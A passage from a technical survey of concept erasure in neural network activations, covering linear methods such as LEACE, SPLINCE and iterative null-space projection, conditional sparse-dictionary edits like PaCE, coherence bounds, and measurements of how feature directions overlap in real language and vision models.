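All of this takes the representation vectors as given, but in practice people usually estimate what to remove by using labelled examples, such as biographies marked by gender. *LEACE* shows that an activation is linearly guarded against a concept if and only if every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept's label. So a linear edit achieves this if and only if P sends the covariance between activation and label to zero.

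In the additive model of activations, if the strength of feature i is independent of all the others, its covariance with the activation is its own variance times its representation vector. Removing the covariance then means removing the representation vector, so the limits above apply unchanged. Erasing a two-valued concept removes one dimension, and erasing a concept with m classes removes at most m − 1, because the class labels add up to a constant.

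Many matrices satisfy the condition, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least on average. It subtracts the average activation and then whitens the data, a linear change of coordinates that gives every direction the same variance. In these coordinates, it finds the component that lies along the concept's covariance with the activations. It then converts that component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the activation. The result is generally a slanted projection.

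A two-dimensional example shows why the slant helps. Let the cat vector be (1, 0) and the happy vector (1, 1), with independent strengths c and h of equal variance, measured from their averages. The activation is then (c + h, h). An orthogonal projection that removes the cat vector gives (0, h), which changes the happy vector from (1, 1) to (0, 1). LEACE gives (h, h), which removes the cat vector and leaves the happy vector unchanged, because LEACE uses the statistics of the activations to determine how much of the first coordinate comes from "happy". This advantage can vanish in superposition. If the dictionary is a tight frame and all features vary equally and independently, the activations already have the same variance in every direction, so whitening does nothing and LEACE is the orthogonal projection.

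Tests on language models suggest that the slant matters a good deal in real networks. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erases part of speech from the input to every layer and measures the error in predicting text, in bits per byte. With the slanted projection, the error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73. An orthogonal projection that removes the same covariance, from a method called SAL, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 obtained by guessing from word frequencies alone. SAL also lacks the added constant, so the slant may not explain the whole difference. Erasing random subspaces of the same rank left the error at 0.69, so the damage comes from which dimensions the edit removes rather than how many.

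If the covariance between activation and concept has rank d, the same condition forces P to send every direction to zero, and the edit replaces each activation with the same average. This can happen with a concept that has more classes than the layer has dimensions, such as the identity of the next word, or with d separate features that have independent representation vectors.

A weak association adds as much to the rank as a strong one. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four factors, such as might come from a patient's full medical record, and four measurements chosen by experts. One factor appears in both sets, one has a correlation of 0.7 with its counterpart, and two have correlations of only 0.3. Because all four correlations are nonzero, erasing everything linearly associated with the expert measurements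 erases all four factors. The paper's method instead removes only the directions whose correlation with the expert measurements exceeds a threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 fully preserves the two weakly shared factors, but a linear reader can still use them to predict about 9% of the variance of each matching measurement.

### Protecting a chosen task

SPLINCE, the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, makes the smallest average change to the activations that erases the concept and leaves their covariance with a chosen task unchanged.

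A solution exists when the representation's covariances with the concept and with the task span subspaces that meet only at zero. This is the earlier condition for exact erasure and retention, with covariances in place of representation vectors. For one two-valued concept and one two-valued task, the condition fails only if the two covariances are parallel. With many concepts and tasks, the ranks of the two covariance matrices can add up to at most d. The penalty for small angles between the subspaces also applies. According to its paper, SPLINCE can distort activations because it prioritizes preserving task information over keeping the change small. SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

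SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same subspace, and the paper proves that a linear classifier retrained on either method's output without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gives the same predictions, because an invertible linear map converts one edited activation into the other. The scores of retrained linear readers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods in He and colleagues' X-ray data. The subspace that an edit sends to zero determines what information linear readers lose, while the slant determines whether a reader whose weights are already fixed can still use the information that remains.

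With fixed readers, the difference between erasure methods can be large. One experiment tested edits meant to stop Llama models from choosing "he" or "she" by occupational stereotype while keeping factual cues, such as the gender of the word "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This factor fell to 5.9 under SAL and 12.1 under LEACE, but rose to 24.3 under SPLINCE. All three methods reduced the effect of stereotypes from 3.6 to between 0.8 and 0.85, where 1 means no effect. SPLINCE best protects the factual cue from being lost, but the model relies on that cue more than it did before the edit, so preserving a covariance exactly does not guarantee that behaviour stays the same. In Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE instead lowered the factor, from 19.0 to 13.4.

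### When concepts occur together

When features are correlated, the covariance of one feature with the activation is a weighted sum of the representation vectors of everything that varies with it, rather than its own vector alone. If "dog" and "leash" have a correlation of 0.8, equal variances and perpendicular vectors, erasing "dog" means removing the direction dog + 0.8 leash. A linear reader that could predict "leash" perfectly before the erasure can then explain only 36% of its variance, even though the two vectors don't overlap.

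*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures this kind of loss. It defines the interference of one concept with another as the fraction by which a probe's score for the second falls after LEACE erases the first. The score is the probe's improvement over a constant guess. In the dog example, the interference for least-squares probes is 0.64, the squared correlation. Superposition would contribute to the same number, so it is a reasonable summary of collateral damage but a poor way to distinguish superposition from correlation. Pont and Garth also trained a transformation to separate unwanted concepts from the task before erasing them. Accuracy on the group of inputs with the lowest accuracy rose by 21.89 points on average, with about as much of the concept still detectable.

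He and colleagues prove that some of this damage is unavoidable. Their task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube. In their data, about 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages one point higher for patients with a collapsed lung, whether or not they have a tube. If it carried no other information about tubes, it would average 0.77 points higher for patients with a tube. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so the score must average 0.77 points lower for patients with a tube than for others with the same diagnosis.

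This forced shift makes a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube look much like a healthy patient without a tube, and it reveals the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis. LEACE lowered the linear diagnosis score from 0.907 to 0.731, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SPLINCE can't avoid the problem, because the proof covers every edit that achieves linear guardedness and keeps a linear task signal. Even an activation that is statistically independent of the concept can still reveal it to someone who knows the task label. For example, if the task and the concept are independent coin flips and the activation records only whether they match, the activation alone carries no information about the concept, but combined with the task label it determines the concept exactly.

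Their alternative is to erase the concept separately within each diagnosis, which removes at most two directions. This brought the diagnosis score back up to 0.865, with about the same leakage to an attacker who knows the diagnosis. Whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube can still be inferred, so the method is suitable only where that inference is acceptable. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the benefit was much smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

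A weaker form of this problem may explain a result in *LEACE*. Erasing gender from the activations for a set of biographies reduced a profession classifier's gender gap among people in the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158. Erasure makes the average activation equal across genders over the whole dataset, but the averages can still differ within a profession, and a retrained linear classifier can use those differences.

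### What remains for non-linear readers

In the additive model with independent features, projecting out a feature's representation vector prevents any reader, however powerful, from recovering that feature. The edited activation is a sum over only the remaining features, so it contains no information about the erased one. If a non-linear reader can still recover the feature after a linear erasure, some assumption has failed. The feature may not lie along a single direction, its strength may depend on other features, or the eraser may have removed a badly estimated direction.

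Non-linear readers can often detect attributes that have been erased. In He and colleagues' tests on face images, small neural networks detected the erased attributes with average scores of 0.863 to 0.903 across four image models, while linear readers scored only 0.538 to 0.554. Each test had one task label, and the attributes are mostly too weakly correlated for that label to explain the gap. The gap could still come from many other features combined, since much of the information in a face correlates with, say, a smile.

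Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, follow LEACE with a rank-two projection that reduces the largest differences in how activations with and without the concept spread around their averages. Together the two steps remove at most three dimensions, out of 768 to 5,376 in the models tested. Removing what remains requires a different kind of edit. *MANCE* trains a non-linear probe, moves each activation in a direction that weakens the concept, and repeats this with new probes because each round can expose information that the last probe missed. The size and direction of the change depend on the activation, so this edit is not a fixed linear map, and the dimension counts above don't limit it. It also doesn't guarantee that no reader can recover the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can guarantee this without destroying other information, unless the process that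 generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

Some of the leakage comes simply from estimating the direction to erase with too few examples. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, generated data in 1,024 dimensions where the concept depended on only one coordinate. When they estimated the direction from 100 examples, a newly trained linear reader still scored 0.881. With 8,000 examples, it scored 0.572. Erasing one direction would have been enough in both cases if they had known it exactly. An edit that erases hundreds of concepts needs enough examples for each, or it removes dimensions without erasing much.

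### Why repeated erasure does not count dimensions

The limits depend on s, the number of dimensions that the erased features occupy. A popular way to estimate this number for a real concept is iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear probe for the concept, projects out the probe's direction, and repeats until new probes fail. The number of rounds is the estimate. Early work with this method described the subspaces of protected attributes such as gender as "dozens to hundreds" of directions. If that were their true size, a layer with 2,304 dimensions would have room to erase only a few dozen such attributes.

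The counts greatly overestimate how many dimensions erasure requires. For 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of 768 dimensions, and classifiers still did better than always guessing the most common class, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

The cat and happy example shows the cause. The cat vector is (1, 0), but the probe that reads "cat" without interference is (1, −1). Repeated erasure first removes the probe's direction, leaving a value proportional to c + 2h. That value still has a correlation of 0.45 with the cat's strength, so a second probe succeeds and a second projection removes everything, including "happy". LEACE removes the cat vector's direction instead and finishes in one step. The repeated method needs only one round when the probe and the representation vector point the same way, which in this example would require the cat and happy vectors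 to be perpendicular.

The count therefore depends on the coordinates, as Jin and colleagues prove. Stretching or slanting the space with an invertible linear map loses no information and changes no linear prediction, but it changes which vectors are perpendicular. In their simplest construction, which has the same form as the cat example, any slant raises the count from one to two, while the smallest number of dimensions whose removal makes the data independent of the concept stays at one. In another construction, with eight dimensions and a concept that occupies two, the count was two in the original coordinates and eight after each of the stretching maps they tried. Rotations don't change the count, because they preserve angles.

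The count can even exceed the size of the space. Jin and colleagues reproduced a published procedure that trains probes for an angle, using two outputs per probe, on four-dimensional data. Without a slant, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With a slant like that of the cat and happy vectors, it continued for an average of 5.75 rounds, up to the cap of eight, although four dimensions can hold only two pairs of independent directions.

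The effect of erasure on real activations also depends on the choice of coordinates. Jin and colleagues applied invertible maps to the activations of V-JEPA2, a video model, stretching some directions up to ten times as much as others. Before any erasure, a linear reader detected hands touching objects with a score of 0.822 in both the original and stretched coordinates. After ten rounds of erasure, it scored 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the stretched ones.

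The dependence disappears if the procedure measures angles in a way that changes with the coordinates, for example by using the covariance of the unedited activations, as LEACE does. In the eight-dimensional test, this method gave a count of two in every trial. Other choices also have this property, so there is no special reason to think covariance describes the concept's meaning. But the rank of the covariance between activation and concept is the same in all coordinates and equals the number of dimensions that must be removed for linear guardedness, so it is the number to use in the limit s + r ≤ d.

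## Edits that first work out which features are active

The limits on fixed linear edits don't apply to a conditional edit, which subtracts a feature only after detecting it. If detection is perfect, the damage to retained features depends on how many unwanted features the input contains, not on the size of the erase set. With false detections, a larger erase set does more damage again. The damage bounds below, like those for linear edits, are original elementary calculations.

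When the retained vectors span the space, a linear edit can't erase another vector e without affecting them, because e is a weighted sum of retained vectors, usually of about d of them. But if at most k features are ever active, no input contains thousands of retained features in exactly the proportions that add up to e, so a conditional edit can treat e as the erased feature and subtract it. In the colour example, red equals minus green minus blue, but a conditional edit can still remove red because colour intensities are never negative.

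### The steps of the edit

Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE*, built a conditional edit for the Llama 2 chat models. They took the 40,000 most frequent words in a collection of English texts, had GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each, and extracted one direction per word from the model's activations on those scenarios. GPT-4 also sorted the words into benign and undesirable ones for a given task, such as making responses less toxic. The edit then processes each activation h in four steps:

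1. Estimate the sparse code, a list of strengths ẑᵢ for which the sum of the terms ẑᵢaᵢ is close to h. A penalty on large strengths sets most of them to zero.
2. Compute the residual, the part of h that this sum fails to explain.
3. Set the strengths of the undesirable features to zero.
4. Add up the remaining terms and put the residual back.

The edited activation is h minus the terms ẑᵢaᵢ for the features in the erase set. If the edit detects no unwanted feature, the activation stays unchanged, however poorly the dictionary reconstructs it. Luo and colleagues keep the residual because it may contain useful information, such as grammar, that their word list doesn't cover. Dropping the residual would add the dictionary's reconstruction error to every activation.

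The dictionary needs the retained features too, although the edit never changes them. Luo and colleagues prove that with only the undesirable vectors in the dictionary and no penalty, the procedure is just orthogonal projection. Suppose again that the cat vector is (1, 0) and the happy vector is (1, 1). If the dictionary contains only "cat", the procedure treats the first coordinate of a happy text's activation as "cat" and subtracts it. If the dictionary contains both vectors, the procedure assigns the whole activation to "happy" and the edit leaves it unchanged.

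### When an activation has only one sparse code

Subtracting the right features is possible only if the activation determines which ones are active. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active features, produce the same activation. Their difference is a combination of at most 2k vectors that adds up to zero. The codes are therefore unique if every set of 2k vectors in the dictionary is linearly independent. The eigenvalue argument behind the coherence bound for projections shows that this holds whenever (2k − 1)μ is below 1, or equivalently

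k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, credits Donoho and Elad, and Gribonval and Nielsen, with showing that basis pursuit finds the correct code under this condition. Tropp proved the same for orthogonal matching pursuit, which is faster. This method picks the dictionary vector with the largest absolute inner product with the activation and subtracts the best fit. It then repeats these steps on what remains, refitting all the chosen vectors each time.

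This method never picks an inactive feature. Let z be the largest absolute strength of any feature in what remains. The absolute value of the readout is at least z(1 − (k − 1)μ) for that feature and at most zkμ for every inactive feature. The first bound is larger exactly when k satisfies the condition. What remains after each step is still a combination of the active vectors, so the same argument applies until nothing is left.

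The condition allows up to 25 active features when μ = 0.02 and up to two when μ = 0.3. A coherence of 0.02 is hard to achieve because, by the Welch bound, it requires at least about 2,400 dimensions for 65,536 vectors.

Tropp notes that the condition is the best possible for equiangular tight frames with d + 1 vectors, such as the three colours. For the colours, μ is 1/2, so the condition allows only one to be active. If two could be active, red at full strength would give the same activation as green and blue both at −1. This counterexample needs negative strengths. If strengths are never negative, two active colours can be identified, so the condition can be too strict for such features.

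The coherence condition can also be too strict, because coherence depends only on the pair of vectors that overlaps most. Tropp gives a refined condition based on the largest total overlap between one vector and several others. In one example, each vector overlaps its neighbour by 0.2, the next by 0.04, and so on. The coherence condition's guarantee covers only two active features there, while the refined one covers any finite number. The refinement helps much less in a random dictionary of 65,536 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, where it raises the guarantee from three active features to about five.

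### How much a retained feature's reading changes

Suppose the edit finds exactly the right features and strengths. It then subtracts zᵢaᵢ for each erased feature that is active. If a retained feature's probe equals its representation vector aⱼ, its reading changes by the sum of zᵢ⟨aⱼ, aᵢ⟩ over those features, so

change in reading ≤ μ × (total strength of the erased features active on this input)

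The bound on the change does not depend on s, the size of the erase set. Even if the set contained every other feature in the dictionary, at most k of them could be active, so the change would be at most kμ.

Calling this change "damage" is slightly unfair, because the retained feature loses only interference from the erased ones. Its own vector is intact, and its reading usually moves closer to its true strength. Less interference may even help. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, found that language models failed more often on tasks combining concepts whose estimated directions were close together. This is a correlation, so something other than interference could be causing the failures.

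The dependence on s comes back if the edit estimates strengths with a plain linear readout, ẑᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, h⟩, and subtracts whatever it finds. An inactive feature then reads as pure interference, which can be as large as kμ. Subtracting that much of its vector can change a retained feature's reading by another factor of μ, or kμ² in all. With up to s inactive features in the erase set, the false detections can add

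s × kμ²

to the damage. In a random dictionary, much of this cancels, but one part doesn't. A retained feature j at full strength adds ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ to the reading of each erase-set feature i. Subtracting that multiple of aᵢ lowers j's own reading by ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩², which averages 1/d. Over the whole erase set, the loss is about s/d, the same as for a projection. This is no coincidence, because subtracting ⟨aᵢ, h⟩aᵢ for every erase-set feature is itself a fixed linear map. The edit's whole advantage comes from its non-linear detection step.

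The simplest way to work out which features are active is to treat readings below a threshold as zero. If every active feature is at full strength, the classical condition guarantees that some threshold separates active from inactive features. With k = 20 and μ = 0.02, any threshold between 0.40 and 0.62 works, and the false-detection term disappears.

Unequal strengths make thresholding much harder. The weakest active feature must then have more than (2k − 1)μ times the strength of the strongest, which is 78% in this example. Orthogonal matching pursuit has no such requirement, because it subtracts strong features before it looks for weak ones. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, prove a less restrictive result for random sets of active features. With high probability, a suitable threshold produces no false detections, but it may miss features much weaker than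 the average active one. The theorem's constants, which they call somewhat conservative, are so large that it does not guarantee detecting even one feature when there are 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions.

### One input with 20 active features

In a random dictionary with d = 2304 and n = 65,536, two vectors typically overlap by about 0.02. Suppose an input activates 20 features at full strength, three of which are in an erase set of 1,000. Because of the overlaps, each active feature has a readout of 1, give or take about 0.09, before any edit.

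Projecting out the 1,000 features sets the readings of the three unwanted ones to zero. It also removes about 43% of the squared length of each of the 17 retained features, leaving their readings at about 0.57, give or take 0.06.

A conditional edit with a threshold of 0.5 checks the same 1,000 features. The 997 inactive ones have readings of 0 ± 0.09, so the threshold is more than five times the typical size of those readings, and the chance that any of them exceeds it is below 1 in 10,000. The edit therefore subtracts only three vectors. The retained features still have readings of 1, now ± 0.08, and these typically change by about 0.04. With a coherence of 0.15, the worst-case bound on that change is 0.45.

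Lower thresholds gradually turn the conditional edit into something like the projection:

| Threshold | Inactive features subtracted | Average reading of a retained feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 997 | 0.57 |
| 0 | about 500 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | about 140 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | about 16 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.00 |

A threshold of zero corresponds to a ReLU with no added constant, which avoids only half the loss.

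The gap between the two edits is smaller if later layers can adapt. After the projection, a retained feature's signal is about 9 times the typical interference, compared with 11 times before the edit and 12 times after the conditional edit. Multiplying the readings by a constant would repair most of the projection's damage, but weights trained before the edit don't do this.

The two edits differ more as the erase set grows. Projecting out 10,000 features would remove the whole activation, since they span all 2,304 dimensions, while the conditional edit would still make less than one false detection per thousand such inputs. If the 1,000 features in the smaller erase set were as common as the rest, about 74% of inputs with 20 active features would contain none of them, so the conditional edit would leave those inputs unchanged.

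### False detections in practice

A language model may have more than twenty features active at once. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 2,304 dimensions. The autoencoder with about 65,000 features had 93 active at a time, far more than the 25 that the classical condition allows even at a coherence of 0.02. If all 93 were at full strength in a random dictionary, a threshold of 0.5 would produce about six false detections in an erase set of 1,000 and lower retained readings by about 2%. With 10,000 features in the erase set, there would be about 64 false detections and a loss of roughly 22%. The loss therefore depends on s again, though much less than it does for a projection. A better detection method might avoid this dependence, since basis pursuit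 can typically recover about 200 active features at this size.

Even when few features are active, a threshold can wrongly detect others that are related to them. Suppose "dog" is in the retain set and three kinds of puppy are in the erase set, each with a cosine of 0.6 to "dog". If a text about an adult dog activates only "dog", with a strength of 1, each puppy feature reads 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 detects all three, and subtracting them lowers the dog reading by 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08, from 1 to −0.08. Orthogonal matching pursuit would pick "dog" first and then stop, because "dog" explains the whole activation. But it can also fail if several related features are active together. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) points out that guarantees of unique codes require nearly uncorrelated vectors, and that concepts such as truthfulness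 and harmlessness may not meet this requirement.

The part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't explain can also cause false detections. It does little harm if it points in a random direction. In the example with 20 active features, an unexplained part making up a sixth of the squared length would raise the typical reading of an inactive feature only from 0.093 to 0.102. A real feature missing from the dictionary is more harmful. If it has a cosine of 0.6 with an erase-set vector, the edit may subtract that vector whenever the missing feature is active. A larger erase set makes such a near match more likely.

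Sparse recovery can tolerate some error of this kind. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) shows that estimates can remain stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad, 2009) gives guarantees for thresholding, matching pursuit and a noise-tolerant form of basis pursuit. For activations that are only approximately sparse, Tropp shows that matching pursuit's error is at most √(1 + 6k) times that of the best k-feature code, provided k is at most 1/(3μ). With μ = 0.02 and k = 16, the bound is almost ten times the best code's error, which is too loose to rule out false detections.

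Results from *PaCE* suggest that its conditional edit causes unwanted changes. A detoxifying edit should ideally leave answers to MMLU alone, because this test of general knowledge consists of harmless questions. But the edit lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 37.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, though only from 54.9% to 54.1% in the 13-billion-parameter one. Projecting out the single direction for "harmful" lowered accuracy further, to 34.1% and 52.9%. The conditional edit thus preserved more accuracy while targeting 50 concepts instead of one. Luo and colleagues warn that projecting out all 50 would badly distort the activations, but the benchmark comparison doesn't test this.

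An edit can also correctly detect that a dictionary feature is active when the target concept is absent, because different concepts can share a feature. Zeroing a shared feature damages every concept that uses it. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active features for each of four parts of speech. In an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, roughly 18% of these features were common to all four lists, compared with 38% for the model's own neurons.

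They therefore tested a graded edit, which reduces a feature in proportion to the probability that its current strength came from the unwanted concept. They scored edits by how much more they impaired the target concept than the others. The graded edit did better on autoencoder features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while zeroing whole features did so in only 19. An autoencoder's cleaner features seem to help mainly when the edit takes into account how strongly they are active.

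### Errors that leave the erased feature behind

Missing an active feature has little effect on retained features but makes the erasure incomplete. A projection removes a feature at any strength, while a conditional edit with a threshold of 0.5 will usually leave a feature at strength 0.4 untouched. Lowering the threshold catches more weak features but also causes more false detections.

An imprecise dictionary vector also leaves part of the feature behind. If its cosine with the true vector is 0.9, subtracting the best fit leaves 19% of the feature's squared length, which a newly trained reader may be able to use. The sparsity penalty on the codes also shrinks the estimated strengths, so the edit subtracts too little. Refitting the detected features without the penalty corrects the shrinkage.

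A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes one weighted sum per feature and applies a fixed function such as a ReLU. This avoids solving an optimisation problem for every activation, a step that nearly tripled the 7-billion-parameter model's time per token in *PaCE*. However, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code when features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active, even if the codes are unique.

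In the colour example, to report green's strength correctly whatever the strengths of red and blue, the encoder's weights for green must be at right angles to both the red and blue vectors. No nonzero vector in the plane is at right angles to both, so the encoder misjudges green on some inputs. In tests with 16 known features, three of them active, in eight dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with an extra hidden layer could predict the true codes more accurately. Misjudging the strength of an active feature mostly affects how completely an edit removes it. The resulting change in a retained reading is at most μ times the error, whatever the size of the erase set.

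Even when an edit correctly detects a feature, erasing it can leave evidence that it was present. If only one feature is erased, subtracting exactly the probe's reading brings that reading to zero. If the feature was absent, the edit does nothing, and the probe still picks up interference of about 0.09 in either direction. A non-linear reader can use this difference to work out that the feature was present. Subtracting the feature's true strength would avoid the problem, because the activation would then be the same as if the feature had never been active. Finding that strength requires identifying the retained features as well, since their interference is part of the probe's reading.

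## How much features overlap in real models

In trained networks, most pairs of features overlap about as little as random directions do. Some features have much closer neighbours, which tend to be related to them in meaning. An edit can therefore do almost no harm on average and still damage the features closest to the ones it erases. The true overlap between these neighbours is less certain, because sparse autoencoders, the main tool for measuring it, create some overlap of their own.

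### Typical pairs and nearest neighbours

Each unit of a sparse autoencoder, called a latent, has a decoder vector that estimates one of the network's representation vectors. The cosines between decoder vectors are therefore the usual measure of overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that these cosines were sharply peaked at zero for several standard autoencoder designs. Random directions would also produce a sharp peak, so the cosine between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour is more informative.

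In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured the cosines between latents and their nearest neighbours in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The cosines were substantially higher than for random vectors, though few were extremely high. In some of the autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. The table compares this measurement and two others with the Welch bound and with random vectors.

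| Vectors | Welch bound | Random vectors | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12: about 262,000 latents, 2,304 dimensions | 0.021 | closest neighbour about 0.1 | mostly well above random; a few above 0.97 |
| Inception-v1 (an image classifier), layer mixed3b: 7,680 latents, 480 dimensions | 0.044 | closest neighbour about 0.17 | very high for a meaningful fraction |
| Gemma-3-12B embeddings: 28 directions for word meanings, 3,840 dimensions | 0 | largest of all 378 cosines about 0.05 | many between 0.1 and 0.3 |

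The most extreme Gemma pairs look like artifacts of training. Michaud and colleagues examined them in one autoencoder with about 262,000 latents and found that all the close neighbours were dead, meaning they never activated in more than 250 million tokens of text. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. The close pairs in Inception-v1 may be duplicates, which the training penalty does little to discourage.

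Even so, a few such pairs make the coherence guarantees almost useless. With μ = 0.97, the condition for a unique sparse code covers only one active feature, and the projection bound places no limit on the damage once two features are erased. Removing the dead latents would lower the coherence, but a single pair with an overlap of 0.5 would still limit the uniqueness guarantee to one active feature. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies vision models, avoids this sensitivity to a single pair by using the Babel function, the measure of total overlap in Tropp's refined condition.

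The cosines also depend on the autoencoder's design. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested an autoencoder that selects latents one at a time, as matching pursuit does, and found that it learned many more overlapping vectors. This design can use closely aligned vectors as long as they are not active on the same input.

Some large overlaps are negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of latents whose encoder vectors are nearly opposite to each other, as are their decoder vectors. Each pair occupies one dimension, so a projection that erases one latent erases both. A conditional edit can remove one and keep the other if the two are never active together.

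### Width matters more than the number of features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlap without an autoencoder by treating every token in a model's vocabulary as a feature. They took each token's vector from the language model head, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for each token. Across the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they found that the mean squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

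The Welch bound and random vectors both predict that the mean squared cosine falls in proportion to 1/d. For 65,536 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, random directions have a mean squared cosine of 0.000434, and the lowest possible value is 0.000419, which is 3.5% less. The average therefore hardly shows whether a network has arranged its vectors perfectly or at random.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of two image-and-caption datasets and found the same trend with width. The mean absolute overlap was smaller for embedding models with more dimensions.

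Liu and colleagues measured overlap in small networks whose features were known. They trained versions of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues with 1,000 features, varying how much more common some features were than others. The features with the longest vectors, mostly the common ones, had a mean squared overlap close to the Welch bound. When features were about equally common, these overlaps also varied less than those of random vectors. The remaining, rarer features overlapped more, and in some cases their overlap barely fell as the network became wider. If the same is true of language models, an edit will tend to disturb rare features more than common ones.

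Adding more features has surprisingly little effect. Among random directions, a vector's closest neighbour typically has the following overlap:

| Number of directions | Dimensions | Overlap with closest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 768 | 0.16 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 0.14 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.08 |

The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions, and Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192. Even with ten trillion features, roughly one for every token of a large training set, the features in Llama would overlap less than 100,000 features would in GPT-2.

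Lower bounds on coherence also rise slowly. For a billion vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0208. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives stronger versions that bound higher powers of the cosines, and the fourth-power version raises the lower bound on coherence to 0.0248.

Crowding alone therefore can't explain the larger overlaps in real models. A network would need more than 10⁴⁵ random directions in 2,304 dimensions before a typical direction had a cosine of 0.3 with its closest neighbour.

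### Overlap follows meaning

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured directions for 28 scales of meaning, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in the embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting vector. For each scale, they averaged the differences between the two words' vectors across ten pairs of opposites. In Gemma-3-12B, many pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The model has far more than 28 dimensions, so all 28 directions could have been perpendicular to each other.

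The overlaps match human associations. In a survey of 1,750 people, words rated high on one scale tended to be rated high on certain others. The more strongly two scales correlated in these ratings, the higher the cosine between the model's directions for them tended to be, with a correlation of 0.76. Three combined dimensions accounted for 40–55% of the variance in the words' positions on the 28 scales, compared with 11% if all 28 had been uncorrelated and equally variable.

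Kozlowski and colleagues then moved words along these directions. They added a vector 0.35 times as long as the word's own, restored the original length, and prompted the model to place the word on a different scale. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, made the model more likely to rate it as kind. Across pairs of scales, this side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between their directions. It averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma 3 model and was weaker in the two larger ones. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

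Linear algebra predicts this proportionality. Adding c times a unit vector u changes the reading along another unit vector v by c⟨u, v⟩, and subtracting it changes the reading by −c⟨u, v⟩. But the geometry may not cause the whole effect. Later layers might link beauty to kindness even if the two directions were perpendicular, because those layers were trained on the same text that produced the geometry.

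Whitening the vectors removes overlap and reduces such side effects, but when Kozlowski and colleagues did this, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. Some of the overlap therefore seems to carry information about how people use these words.

Results from Peng and colleagues suggest that the network's basic features may overlap much less. Among a group of related directions in their autoencoders, the median cosine was 0.144 with about 32,000 latents but 0.008 with 131,000. Their explanation is that latents in small autoencoders are like molecules, each combining several atomic features. In a 2,048-latent autoencoder, the latent for the prefix "ab" was roughly 0.85 times its own atomic vector plus 0.36 times the vector for the prefix "a". The latents for "ap" and "as" contained similar amounts of "a". Even if the atomic vectors were perpendicular, this shared part would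 give any two of the three latents a cosine of about 0.12. The 131,000-latent autoencoder could also use twice as many latents at once as the 32,000-latent one, so size may not be the only reason for the change.

The two findings are compatible. A concept such as "kind" may be a combination of atomic features, including a general one for goodness. If goodness contributes a component of 0.5 to the unit vectors of two concepts, their cosine is 0.25 even when all the atomic vectors are perpendicular. Erasing such a concept would then disturb related ones, but erasing individual atomic features might not, if they could be identified.

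### Why close neighbours matter more than the average

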